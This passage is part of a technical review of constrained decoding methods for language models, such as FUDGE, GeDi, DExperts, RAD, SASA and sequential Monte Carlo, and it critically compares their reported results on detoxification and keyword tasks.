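|---|---|---|---|---|
| summer | 0.30 | −1.20 | −2.4 | −6.00 |
| night | 0.20 | −1.61 | −2.3 | −6.21 |
| winter | 0.15 | −1.90 | −2.0 | −5.90 |
| day | 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.5 | −7.30 |

Ordinary beam search would keep "summer" and "night". The modified search keeps "winter" and "summer", with "winter" in front.

The program scores only candidates that the base model already ranks highly. If "winter" had been the fifth most probable word, the program would never have scored it. For the keyword task, Tu and colleagues avoid this limit by adding the keywords' tokens to the candidates at every step. Toxicity and faithfulness to a passage have no comparable list of tokens to add.

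For toxicity, the program samples instead of searching. It uses the score to adjust the 50 most probable tokens, removes the least probable ones by top-k or nucleus sampling, and draws the next token from those that remain. The control weight was chosen by trying values on 50 samples. The program has to score each candidate separately, so decoding time rises in proportion to the number of candidates.

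### Ranking pairs of texts

The score is only useful if it is higher for text that fits the constraint better. Tu and colleagues tested this by assembling pairs in which one text satisfies the constraint better than the other, and counting how often the score ranked them correctly. Random guessing would be right half the time. They tested both complete texts and beginnings of texts, and decoding depends on scoring the beginnings.

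For keywords, the better sentence in each pair came from CommonGen, a dataset in which each sentence has to use a given set of words. The worse one came from ChatGPT, which continued the first few words of the better sentence and left out at least one keyword. Most models ranked these complete sentences well. Tu and colleagues then cut the sentences short so that the two texts in a pair differed only in the last word. Accuracy fell sharply, although many open models stayed above 60%.

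Some of that fall comes from the test's design. The program picked the last word of the worse text at random from ChatGPT's sentence, so it could be a word like "the", after which the keywords are still easy to include. Even an estimator that knew the exact future satisfaction probability could not rank such a pair reliably. But a decoder faces this kind of choice at every step, so high accuracy on complete sentences is weak evidence that the score will guide it well. Models trained to judge whether one sentence entails another also did well on the keyword test, though they were much smaller than the language models.

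Tu and colleagues built the toxicity test's 2,720 pairs from human ratings released with DExperts, an earlier detoxification method. Each pair had one prompt and two continuations with different toxicity ratings. The shortened version kept only the first word of each continuation. Most language models scored little above 50%, and only a few passed 60%. Falcon-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Technology Innovation Institute, did best.

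Even these figures may overstate the score's accuracy, because Tu and colleagues did not count pairs with nearly identical scores as errors. If a tenth of the pairs were such ties and counted as correct, a model that guessed on all the others would reach 55% accuracy.

The test of factual correctness used 2,000 pairs, and several models exceeded 60%. A score that is right 60% of the time ranks two in five pairs incorrectly. It can still help over many steps if its mistakes are scattered, but not if it makes the same mistake at every step. The likelihood of a passage is prone to repeated mistakes because it is affected by shared words. If a passage says a bridge opened in 1931, then "The bridge opened in 1932" shares nearly all the words of the correct sentence and should make most of the passage about as probable as the correct sentence does.

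### Keywords

The method succeeds most clearly on the keyword task. Coverage is the average percentage of required keywords that appear in the output, and BLEU-4 measures how much the output overlaps with human-written reference sentences, based on sequences of up to four words. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat is a chat model from Meta, and Text-Davinci-003 is a much larger OpenAI model used for comparison.

| Model and decoding | Coverage (%) | BLEU-4 |
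|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct, greedy | 88.7 | 13.7 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct, beam search | 87.5 | 14.1 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct, scored | 93.3 | 15.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, greedy | 93.6 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, beam search | 93.8 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, scored | 95.2 | 17.8 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct, greedy | 88.7 | 14.5 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct, beam search | 89.4 | 17.2 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored | 97.6 | 17.7 |
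| Text-Davinci-003 | 96.1 | 17.6 |

Keyword coverage rose by 1.4 to 8.2 points over beam search for all three models, and the sentences moved slightly closer to the human references. With the score, Falcon-40B-Instruct covered more keywords than Text-Davinci-003. Setting the control weight too high hurt performance.

This score works unusually well for keyword constraints. Language models tend to copy words that have just appeared, so once "snow" is in the text, a constraint that lists "snow" becomes more probable. The score can therefore reward a keyword as soon as the decoder adds it, without having to predict anything. Adding the keywords to the candidates also ensures that the decoder can choose them. A harmless sentence contains no equivalent word that would raise the score.

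Coverage also makes the results look more complete than they are. If a sentence needs four keywords and omissions are independent, 93.3% coverage leaves about a quarter of sentences missing at least one keyword, and even 97.6% leaves about one in eleven. When the constraint is a precise rule like this one, a method can enforce it fully by using a simpler model to compute the probability that the continuation will satisfy it. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports 100% satisfaction of logical constraints for methods based on hidden Markov models.

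### Toxicity

Tu and colleagues followed the standard protocol on 1,000 prompts. They used Falcon-7B-Instruct and Alpaca-7B, which Stanford researchers made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions.

| | Falcon, baseline | Falcon, scored | Alpaca, baseline | Alpaca, scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average maximum toxicity | 0.371 | 0.287 | 0.272 | 0.235 |
| Toxicity probability | 0.215 | 0.125 | 0.140 | 0.108 |
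| Distinct-1 | 0.549 | 0.583 | 0.471 | 0.471 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.839 | 0.782 | 0.714 | 0.584 |
| Distinct-3 | 0.843 | 0.762 | 0.745 | 0.574 |

Toxicity probability fell by 42% for Falcon and 23% for Alpaca, while average maximum toxicity fell by 23% for Falcon and 14% for Alpaca. With 1,000 prompts, Falcon's improvement is far too large to be chance. Alpaca's fall in toxicity probability, from 0.140 to 0.108, is a little over two standard errors, assuming the two sets of results are independent, so it is probably real but imprecisely measured.

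Tu and colleagues call the loss of diversity minor, which is fair for Falcon, whose distinct-3 fell by 10%. But Alpaca's distinct-3 fell by 23%, the same relative drop as in its toxicity probability.

The loss of diversity also makes the toxicity figures harder to interpret, because both depend on the worst of 25 continuations. If the continuations resemble one another, 25 draws give fewer separate chances of a toxic one. Under the simplifying assumption that all prompts carry the same risk, Falcon's toxicity probability would fall from 0.215 to 0.125 if its 25 continuations became only as varied as 14 independent ones, even if a typical continuation stayed just as toxic. For Alpaca, the equivalent number is 19. Falcon's 10% fall in distinct-3 seems too small to account for all of its improvement. The doubt is more serious for Alpaca, which lost more diversity and improved less. The toxic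 fraction would help to resolve this doubt, but the toxicity table doesn't include it.

The distinct-n figures also suggest that the text may have become shorter. Falcon's distinct-1 rose while its distinct-3 fell, which would be odd if the text had only become more repetitive. Shorter texts tend to have a higher distinct-1 because they have fewer chances to repeat a word. But a text of L words contains only L − 2 three-word sequences, so its distinct-3 cannot exceed (L − 2)/L, which is 0.90 for 20 words and 0.75 for eight. If the score led the model to stop earlier, toxicity could have fallen partly because there was less text to judge. The table gives no average lengths, so this is a conjecture.

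It doesn't report perplexity either, so the text may also have become less fluent. Toxicity on Falcon fell substantially when decoding used a score with weak ranking accuracy, but the experiment compares the method only with ordinary sampling. It therefore doesn't show whether the method works better than a trained predictor or the word list that Ahmed and colleagues used.

### Question answering

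The question-answering experiments used the ASQA and ELI5 questions from ALCE, with two worked examples and three retrieved passages in the prompt. Tu and colleagues report that the method improved correctness here too. They measured correctness by recall of the reference answers, which doesn't penalise invented statements.

The main comparison keeps only the questions whose retrieved passages support the answer, which limits what the improvement shows. On those questions, making the text follow the passages more closely also brings it closer to the reference answer. In ordinary use, a search often returns passages that don't contain the answer, and following them more closely could make the output worse.

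The constraint was either a retrieved passage, which any system would have available, or the three reference claims that ALCE uses to grade an ELI5 response. With the reference claims, the decoder is steered towards the same claims it is graded on, so the test can show that the score can move a model towards a known answer, but not whether it helps a system that has to find the answer.

A length-normalised score also changes little with each new word when the constraint is a passage. A passage of 100 words might have 130 tokens, and adding one word to the answer leaves the probability of most of them unchanged. If the new word makes a single passage token ten times as probable, R rises by log(10)/130, or 0.018. With a control weight of 1, this raises the word's probability by less than 2% relative to the alternatives. For a constraint of 12 tokens, the same change would raise it by 21%. A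 control weight that works for a short sentence may therefore have almost no effect for a passage.

Tu and colleagues also ran a human evaluation on 30 questions. With 30 cases, a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the evaluation can detect only large differences between methods.

### Later comparisons

Work from 2025 in the same line of research has moved towards other ways of getting the score. Weng and colleagues discuss the method briefly as related work. The detoxification test in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* compares against trained predictors, a fine-tuning method and an earlier controller based on a hidden Markov model, but not against a score from a constraint written in words. Ranking the method against these alternatives would require testing them all with the same prompts, base model and version of Perspective.

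The much stronger models released since 2023 might judge unfinished text more accurately than Falcon-7B-Instruct did, but they might also need this method less, as LLaMA-2-13B-Chat did on toxicity. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates can be imprecise and suggest fine-tuning the scoring model in future work. Fine-tuning would again require labelled examples, removing most of the difference between this method and a trained predictor.

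## Predictors trained to judge unfinished text

Developers who have labelled examples can train a network on them instead of writing the constraint in words. The network reads a prefix and estimates the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint. Only finished texts need labels. The developer cuts each one at random points or after every token, then trains the network to predict the whole text's label from each prefix.

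This works because the same opening can lead to different endings. Suppose "My boss is such" opens 100 training texts, and 50 of them turn into insults. The predictor is trained on the same input 50 times with each label, and the output that minimises its average error is 0.5, the share of those texts that stayed clean. Real training sets rarely contain the same long prefix twice, so the predictor has to generalise from similar openings.

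Another way to train a predictor is to make each prefix's score match the expected score one token later, which is 0.66 for "My boss is" in the running example. Only finished texts need labels. A target of 0.66 is much less noisy than a label of 0 or 1, but its accuracy depends on the later scores. If the predictor wrongly gave "such" 0.9, the target for the shorter prefix would also rise to 0.9, and the error would spread to earlier prefixes. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that both kinds of training performed similarly in Controlled Decoding, Mudgal and colleagues' method.

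### FUDGE and NADO

FUDGE, short for Future Discriminators for Generation, trains on final labels. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, write the decoding rule as

P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × P(a | x₁…xᵢ)

where a means that the finished text has the desired attribute. This is exact reweighting, except that a predictor supplies the last factor. At each step, the program:

1. Takes the 200 most probable next tokens from the base model and drops the rest.
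2. Adds each of them to the prefix and runs the predictor on the result.
3. Multiplies each token's base probability by the predictor's output.
4. Rescales the products to add up to 1 and chooses the next token from them.

Limiting the choice to 200 candidates saves time, but it excludes every other token, even if one of those is the only token that could fix a bad sentence. Yang and Klein say FUDGE cannot guarantee the attribute because of this limit and the predictor's errors.

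One of Yang and Klein's tests was to complete a Shakespeare couplet from its first line. The second line had to rhyme, follow the metre for exactly ten syllables and end a sentence. GPT-2 Medium wrote 10 million training texts, which contained practically no correct couplets. Yang and Klein therefore trained a separate predictor for each requirement and added the logarithms of the predictors' outputs, which treats the requirements as independent. FUDGE succeeded on 44% of the couplets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for plain GPT-2, though perplexity rose from 44 to 71. In one couplet, FUDGE had written seven syllables of a line that had to rhyme with "fear". It ended the line with "pretty clear" because "clear" alone would have left it too short.

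In that test, the base model wrote the training texts, and Mudgal and colleagues show that final labels lead to the right target under this condition. For a translation task, Yang and Klein trained a formality predictor on human writing. The average formality score of the translations rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, with no loss of translation quality. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of the training texts. Yang and Klein's paper has no toxicity experiment.

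NADO always trains on text written by the base model. *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) starts from any function that gives a yes-or-no verdict on a finished text. The function labels the base model's samples, and a network learns to turn these verdicts into guidance for each token. The method needs no human labels beyond those used to build the function. *DiNADO* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an improved version, reports that the original depends heavily on an extra penalty that keeps each prefix's score consistent with the expected score one token later. It also reports that the training signal fades when the base model rarely satisfies the constraint.

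Toxicity has the opposite imbalance, because most continuations are harmless. If 97% of samples are non-toxic, a predictor that returned 0.97 for every prefix would have a low average error but would not change the output, because only differences between candidates affect it. The two NADO papers, by Meng and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues, test required words and formality but not toxicity.

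### Comparing two language models

FUDGE runs its predictor once for every candidate token. GeDi and DExperts avoid this by scoring candidates with language models, which give a probability to every possible next token in a single pass.

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, fine-tune one language model to write text of a class named at the start, such as toxic or non-toxic. During decoding, this model reads the prefix once under each class. If c is the desired class and c̄ the undesired one, Bayes' rule gives

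P(c | x₁…xₜ) = P(c) P(x₁…xₜ | c) / [P(c) P(x₁…xₜ | c) + P(c̄) P(x₁…xₜ | c̄)]

The comparison also removes what the two classes share. A class model trained on film reviews tends to turn any prompt into a film review, but "cinematic" is about equally likely in good and bad reviews, so the ratio doesn't raise the word's probability.

DExperts uses two separately fine-tuned models, an expert for desirable text and an anti-expert for undesirable text. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combine their logits, which are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

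new logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

The program first discards tokens outside the base model's nucleus, so the experts cannot bring back an improbable one. It then multiplies each remaining token's base probability by the ratio of its expert probability to its anti-expert probability, raised to the power α, where α is the control weight.

FUDGE and NADO are trained to estimate the future. GeDi weighs the evidence in the whole prefix, and DExperts compares only the next token under two models. Neither GeDi nor DExperts looks at a continuation, but both can still carry information about one, because their models learned from complete texts. If toxic comments often contain "such" a few words before an insult, the toxic model gives "such" a high probability. The running example shows what would happen with perfect class models that had learned from the base model's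 own texts:

| Token | Base model | Non-toxic model | Toxic model | GeDi's P(c) | Expert ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| such | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| often | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

GeDi's formula recovers the true values of 0.5 and 0.9 exactly. The expert ratio is proportional to the odds, F/(1 − F), which exaggerates the difference. With α = 1, DExperts would lower the probability of "such" from 0.60 to 0.14, whereas exact reweighting would lower it to 0.45. With α = 2, the value that Liu and colleagues used for toxicity, it would fall to about 0.02. Odds also exaggerate differences between two nearly harmless tokens, as does the score from Tu and colleagues.

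In practice, GeDi departs from its formula too. Krause and colleagues divide the log probabilities by the length of the text so far. This made generation more robust, but it also means that each new token counts for less as the text grows. They then raise the result to a power greater than 1 and remove tokens with low class probabilities. They describe these steps as heuristics that worked well but may not be optimal.

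Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The expert and anti-expert were copies of the same model, fine-tuned on comments that human annotators had rated for toxicity:

| | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.6 |
| Base model and anti-expert | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 |
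| Base model, expert and anti-expert | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |

Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments hardly helped by itself. Most of the improvement came from the anti-expert, the toxic model that the decoder steers away from, and the expert recovered much of the lost fluency. GeDi reached a toxicity probability of 0.217 in the same test, at a perplexity of 60. Experts based on GPT-2 Small reduced toxicity just as much. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training were enough to bring average maximum toxicity down to roughly GeDi's level, so a developer with an unusual definition of harm could build an anti-expert quickly.

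Human raters compared pairs of continuations for 120 prompts. They judged DExperts less toxic 10% more often than they judged GPT-2 less toxic, and rated the two equally fluent. This difference looks smaller than the fourfold drop in toxicity probability because the automatic measure counts the worst of 25 continuations, while most randomly drawn pairs contain nothing toxic for a rater to notice.

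### Reward-Augmented Decoding

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, go back to a predictor that reads each candidate and make it cheaper to run. Their method, RAD, uses a reward model, meaning a network that gives a text a numerical score. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small for this on two million public comments, each labelled with a toxicity level between 0 and 1. For a comment of l tokens with the label r̂, the training loss is

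[1 × (r₁ − r̂)² + 2 × (r₂ − r̂)² + … + l × (rₗ − r̂)²] / (1 + 2 + … + l)

where rₜ is the prediction after t tokens. Every prefix is trained towards the final label, as in FUDGE, but longer prefixes count for more. In a comment of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. This makes sense because the first word says little about how a comment will end.

RAD saves computation because its reward model processes text only from left to right. In a network that processes text in both directions, adding a token changes the internal representation of every earlier token, so the program has to process the whole text again. In RAD's reward model, the earlier representations stay the same, so the program stores them and computes only the new token. With 20 candidates at each of 20 steps, it processes 400 tokens instead of 4,200, not counting the prompt. The number of tokens processed grows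 in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square.

RAD then multiplies each candidate's base probability by exp(βρ), where ρ is the reward, higher for less toxic text, and β is the control weight. For rewards of 0.5 and 0.9, a weight of about 1.5 would match exact reweighting. Deng and Raffel used weights from 10 to 500. At 100, a difference of 0.01 in reward changes the relative probability of two tokens by a factor of 2.7, so RAD acts more like a filter than like conditioning. The reward model's typical error on test comments was about 0.12, which would badly distort the probabilities at this weight if it affected one candidate alone. But the candidates differ only in their last token, so much of the error is probably common to all of them and cancels.

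The table shows results on 10,000 non-toxic prompts with 20 candidates per step. LLaMA 65B was the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models.

| Base model | Control weight | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | none | 0.384 | 0.257 | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 Large | 10 | 0.265 | 0.076 | 12.5 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 Large | 50 | 0.183 | 0.014 | 13.1 | 0.84 |
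| GPT-2 Large | 100 | 0.148 | 0.005 | 13.7 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 Large | 300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 20.0 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA 65B | none | 0.337 | 0.215 | 10.4 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 65B | 100 | 0.232 | 0.081 | 12.3 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA 65B | 500 | 0.133 | 0.019 | 28.6 | 0.73 |

On GPT-2 Large, a weight of 100 nearly eliminated continuations above the toxicity threshold and slightly reduced fluency and diversity. With 50 candidates instead of 20, toxicity was about the same but perplexity rose to 19.0, because the reward could then favour less likely words. RAD was much less effective on LLaMA at the same weight. Deng and Raffel suspect the tokenizer is the cause. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large split text into tokens in the same way, but LLaMA splits it differently, so the reward model may receive sequences unlike those it was trained on. They recommend using a reward model from the same family as the base model.

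They also report that RAD beats DExperts and the other methods that reweight tokens. The toxicity comparison is fair because they rescored the older outputs with Perspective in mid-2023. Rescoring lowered DExperts' toxicity probability from 0.128 to 0.021, another effect of the changing classifier, while RAD's was 0.014 at a weight of 50. The fluency comparison is weaker because the two teams probably sampled differently. Plain GPT-2 has a perplexity of 25.5 in Liu and colleagues' table but 11.3 in the RAD table. DExperts has a perplexity of 32.4 and RAD 13.1, which are increases of 27% and 15% over their respective baselines.

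### Rewards learned only from finished texts

Developers often have a reward model already, trained on human preferences between complete answers, and it is tempting to run it on prefixes. Rashid and colleagues prove that nothing guarantees sensible results. Such a model usually learns by minimising

−log σ(r(preferred text) − r(rejected text))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the scores of finished texts. A reward model could therefore give zero to every unfinished text and the correct score to every finished one, and its loss would be perfect. A decoder using it would receive no guidance until the last token.

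A toxicity classifier could fail in a less extreme way. If it was trained only on whole comments, it may treat "My boss is such" as a complete, odd and harmless comment. It would then score how toxic the text is so far, and the decoder would react only when an insult was already among the candidates, much as a banned-word list does.

To fix this, Rashid and colleagues train on prefixes. They cut both texts of each pair to the same length and keep the original preference label. Two answers can begin with the same words, so an individual label may be meaningless, but the labels are informative on average. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefixes' scores determines the probability that the first belongs to the preferred answer.

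They compared this with ARGS, a 2024 method by Khanov, Burapacheep and Li that applies a full-text reward model to prefixes. Both methods chose the highest-scoring token at each step, and a separate reward model graded 100 outputs per task. On summaries of Reddit posts, ARGS scored 1.57 and the prefix-trained version 2.06, with standard errors of about 0.2, while ordinary sampling scored −0.11. On dialogue, both methods scored −0.97. The full-text model was therefore quite useful on summaries, although the theorem allows it to be useless. Networks generalise to some degree from whole texts to partial ones, but how well seems to vary by task. The experiments did not include toxicity.

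The theorem does not apply to RAD, because RAD's loss covers every prefix, although Rashid and colleagues sometimes group it with the methods that train only on full texts. The theorem partly applies to GeDi, whose language-modelling loss covers every token but whose additional loss, which improves its classification, uses complete texts.

RAD and the prefix-trained reward model share a different limitation because they learned from fixed collections of text, not from the base model's own writing. Training on the base model's samples corrects this, but the developer then has to repeat the training for every new base model, as Rashid and colleagues point out about Controlled Decoding.

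### Using the base model's own representations

A base model already computes a detailed internal representation of the prefix in order to predict the next token. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, use this representation in place of a separate reward model. Their method, self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA), works as follows:

1. The base model reads about two million labelled comments, and the program keeps the vector that it computes at the last token of each.
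2. The program calculates the average vector of the toxic comments, the average of the non-toxic ones, and how the vectors spread around these averages. A formula then gives the flat boundary that best separates the two groups, assuming that both have the same bell-shaped spread.
3. During decoding, the base model reads the prefix with each candidate token added, and the program measures how far the new vector lies on the non-toxic side of the boundary.
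4. The program converts these distances into shares that add up to 1, multiplies them by the control weight, and adds them to the base model's logits.

Finding the boundary requires labelled comments but no iterative training. Ko and colleagues prove that the last step optimally balances a high score against staying close to the base model. The proof covers one token at a time and takes the score as given, so it does not show that the finished text will be the best available.

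SASA learns only from finished comments, so Rashid and colleagues' objection applies to it. It still did well against RAD on Llama 2 7B, a Meta model without safety training. The "challenging" prompts are those that led every model Gehman and colleagues tested to produce toxic text.

| Prompts | Method and control weight | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
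| Non-toxic | none | 0.323 | 0.190 | 5.14 |
| Non-toxic | RAD, 500 | 0.143 | 0.027 | 6.41 |
| Non-toxic | SASA, 100 | 0.146 | 0.035 | 7.34 |
| Non-toxic | SASA, 500 | 0.101 | 0.021 | 7.59 |
| Challenging | none | 0.870 | 0.974 | 5.28 |
| Challenging | RAD, 500 | 0.481 | 0.499 | 7.33 |
| Challenging | SASA, 500 | 0.426 | 0.447 | 7.20 |

SASA reached the lowest toxicity on both sets. But at nearly equal average maximum toxicity on the non-toxic prompts (0.143 and 0.146), RAD's text was more fluent and had a lower toxicity probability. SASA was ahead on both measures only on the challenging prompts. The difference in training may explain this. A score for present toxicity is enough when the next word is likely to be a swear word, but an innocuous prompt requires predicting toxicity further ahead. Consistent with this explanation, adding a list of 403 banned words to SASA on the challenging prompts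 cut average maximum toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178, though perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7. The explanation remains a conjecture because the methods also differ in other ways. SASA uses a model with seven billion parameters and matching tokens, while RAD uses GPT-2 Small with mismatched tokens.

Ko and colleagues also applied SASA to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. On the challenging prompts, toxicity probability fell from 0.892 to 0.171, a much larger drop than on Llama 2. They suggest that alignment training makes a model's internal representations more informative about toxicity. If so, this kind of method would work better on newer models, even where there is less toxicity to remove. The table for this experiment has no results for RAD, and it omits perplexity, so the effect on fluency is unclear.

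### Tests in 2025 and 2026

RAD and SASA have since become baselines for newer methods. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran both on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Large. Their method, TIDE, has no trained predictor. It makes small random changes to the prompt's numerical representation, scores the resulting completions with a toxicity classifier, and shifts the representation in the direction that lowers the score. It stops once a completion scores below 0.5.

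They report that TIDE usually gave the best balance of toxicity and fluency. The methods are not quite comparable, since TIDE can check complete outputs and try again, while RAD and SASA must choose each token based only on the text so far. The comparison also used three completions per prompt at a temperature of 0.1, where a model nearly always picks its most probable token. The standard test draws 25 completions per prompt with more variety, so it exposes more of the rare failures that a predictor has to anticipate.

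TRACE (Weng and colleagues, 2025) trains a much simpler predictor than any of these networks. It learns one weight for each token in the vocabulary and multiplies the weights of all the tokens in a text to estimate whether the text is non-toxic. This classifier ignores word order and learns only from finished texts. Weng and colleagues nevertheless report better detoxification than with neural predictors such as GeDi and FUDGE, because a hidden Markov model supplies the likely continuations of a prefix, so the classifier doesn't have to guess them.

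## Looking ahead by sampling or with a simpler model

A program can evaluate each candidate token by generating trial continuations and checking them, which requires no predictor trained on unfinished text. But a few continuations give an unreliable estimate, and many take too long to generate. Researchers have tried to get more information from each sample, and some have replaced the base model with a simpler one to look ahead, so that a program can sum the probabilities of continuations exactly.

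### Writing a few tokens ahead

*NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* borrows from A\*, a classic route-finding algorithm that ranks each partial route by its length so far plus an estimate of the distance left. For text, the first part is the log probability of the tokens already chosen, and the second comes from a short lookahead. When a sentence has to contain certain keywords, the program does the following for each candidate token:

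1. The base model continues the text for a few tokens. In the simplest version, it always picks the most probable one.
2. At every position in this continuation, the program reads off the probability that the base model gives to a keyword that is still missing, and it keeps the highest value.
3. It adds the logarithm of that value, multiplied by a control weight, to the candidate's score.

The keyword doesn't have to appear in the lookahead. Suppose "snow" is still missing, and the base model continues "I drive my car during the winter" with "when it is cold". If "snow" had a 20% chance at one of those positions, the program uses that 20%, which it would miss if it checked only the generated words.

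With plain GPT-2 on the CommonGen keyword task, adding lookahead to the search raised BLEU-4 from 24.7 to 28.6. Keyword coverage rose only from 96.7% to 97.1%, since the search without lookahead already included nearly all the keywords, though often awkwardly. Given "ball", "dog", "mouth" and "run", another earlier method produced "A dog is run over by a ball and bites his mouth", while the search with lookahead produced "A dog running with a ball in its mouth".

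Results improved as the lookahead grew to about five to seven tokens, then got worse. This is unsurprising when the lookahead is a single continuation, because a longer continuation is less likely to match what the base model generates. If the most probable token had a probability of 0.5 at every position, sampling from the base model would reproduce a five-token continuation only 3% of the time and a ten-token one 0.1% of the time.

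The method is hard to carry over to toxicity, partly because there is no single word whose probability the program could read off. Also, when the method generates several lookaheads for a candidate, it uses the highest score among them. That makes sense in a search for one good sentence, but a decoder that samples gets a typical continuation, so it needs the average score. In the running example, half of the texts that begin "My boss is such" turn into insults, but the best of several would almost certainly be harmless, so "such" would look as safe as "often".

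### Rare outcomes

An average over samples is least reliable when the outcome is rare. If F is the true probability of success and the program draws N continuations, the typical error of its estimate, as a fraction of F, is

√((1 − F) / (F × N))

If a property appears in 1% of continuations, estimating its probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes 9,900 samples per candidate token. With 25 samples, there is a 78% chance that none has the property. The estimate is then zero, and multiplying the token's probability by it bans the token.

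In detoxification, success is common, so a candidate token is unlikely to score zero, but the differences between candidates are small. If two tokens each lead to toxic text 5% of the time, scores based on 25 samples per token will differ by chance in nearly three cases out of four, and the decoder will rank one token above an equally good one.

### Sequential Monte Carlo and gradient-based sampling

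Trial continuations are wasteful because the program throws them away after scoring them. Sequential Monte Carlo instead works with a set of partial texts, any of which may become the output. At each step, the program:

1. Extends every partial text by one token. The token comes from the base model or from another distribution, called the proposal.
2. Gives each text a weight, which is its new satisfaction score divided by its previous one. If the proposal differs from the base model, the weight includes a correction for the difference.
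3. Draws a new set of the same size from the old one, in proportion to the weights. This tends to copy heavy texts and drop light ones.

The satisfaction score here is the twist function that Zhao and colleagues derive. Suppose that six of ten copies of "My boss is" continue with "such" and four with "often". With the true scores of 0.5 and 0.9, the two groups' total weights are in the ratio 3.0 to 3.6. Resampling ten copies by weight gives an average of 4.5 with "such" and 5.5 with "often", which matches the proportions of 0.45 and 0.55 from exact reweighting.

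With an inaccurate twist function, the procedure needs more samples, but the result can still be accurate. When the texts are complete, the program replaces the last estimate in each weight with the verifier's score, so with enough texts the outcome approaches the conditional distribution. If the twist function gave every prefix the same score, the procedure would be the same as generating complete texts and choosing among them by the verifier's score.

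Ahmed and colleagues distinguish two sources for the scores, the twist functions that Zhao and colleagues train and the verifier that Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) run on the partial texts. Ahmed and colleagues, who propose a competing method, object that the number of texts needed can grow exponentially and that a badly chosen proposal greatly weakens the results. They also point out that resampling reduces diversity. Even if ten texts have equal weights, each has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of not being copied into the next set. About a third of the set therefore disappears at each draw, and after several draws most of the remaining texts share an opening. A program can limit this by resampling only when the weights have become very uneven.

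*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) describes MuCoLa, a method that revises all of a text's tokens together instead of writing them from left to right. It starts with a fixed number of random tokens and revises them for up to 250 rounds. It works on each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. In each round, the program calculates how small changes to the embeddings would affect the text's probability and a classifier's toxicity score. It then adjusts the embeddings to make the text more probable and less toxic, adds random noise, and replaces each embedding with the nearest one that belongs to a real token. The classifier's weight in this adjustment grows while the toxicity score is above 0.01 and shrinks towards zero once the score is below that. Because the classifier always scores a full-length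 text, the program doesn't have to estimate how an unfinished text will continue.

On GPT-2 Large, MuCoLa cut toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.088, while perplexity rose from 25.5 to 29.9. In the same comparison, DExperts reached 0.118 with a perplexity of 38.2. MuCoLa requires the output length in advance and is 15 to 20 times slower than ordinary decoding. In a separate sentiment test, many of its 50-token outputs ended in repetition.

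### One sample and its neighbours

SConE, the method from Ahmed and colleagues, tries to learn more from each trial continuation by also estimating how the verifier would score similar texts. At each step:

1. The program keeps the ten most probable next tokens and drafts a 25-token continuation after each.
2. A second model, ModernBERT, revises the draft. It predicts a missing token from the words on both sides, so it can redraw several positions at once.
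3. ModernBERT gives the probability of every alternative token at each position, assuming that the rest of the draft stays the same. The program then treats the positions as independent, as in locally constrained resampling. The result is a distribution over a vast number of sentences close to the draft.
4. The program calculates the average embedding of all these sentences. Because the positions are independent, it only has to average the possible tokens at each position and combine the results.
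5. The verifier scores the draft alone. The program also calculates the gradient, which measures how the score would change if the embedding moved slightly.

If s is the draft and q the verifier's score, the estimate is

average score ≈ q(s) + gradient × (average embedding − embedding of s)

Suppose a draft scores 0.90 for non-toxicity, but its neighbours are on average slightly closer to insults, which lowers the score by 0.15. The program then uses 0.75 for that candidate.

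The formula is a linear approximation around the draft's score, so it works badly where the score jumps, as it can when changing one word turns a remark into a slur. It can also give values below 0 or above 1. Perhaps for this reason, the paper's pseudocode puts the estimates through a softmax, which multiplies each base probability by the exponential of the estimate instead of the estimate itself. If the estimates stayed between 0 and 1, no candidate could gain more than a factor of about 2.7 over another at one step, a limit that the paper's equations for exact conditioning don't have.

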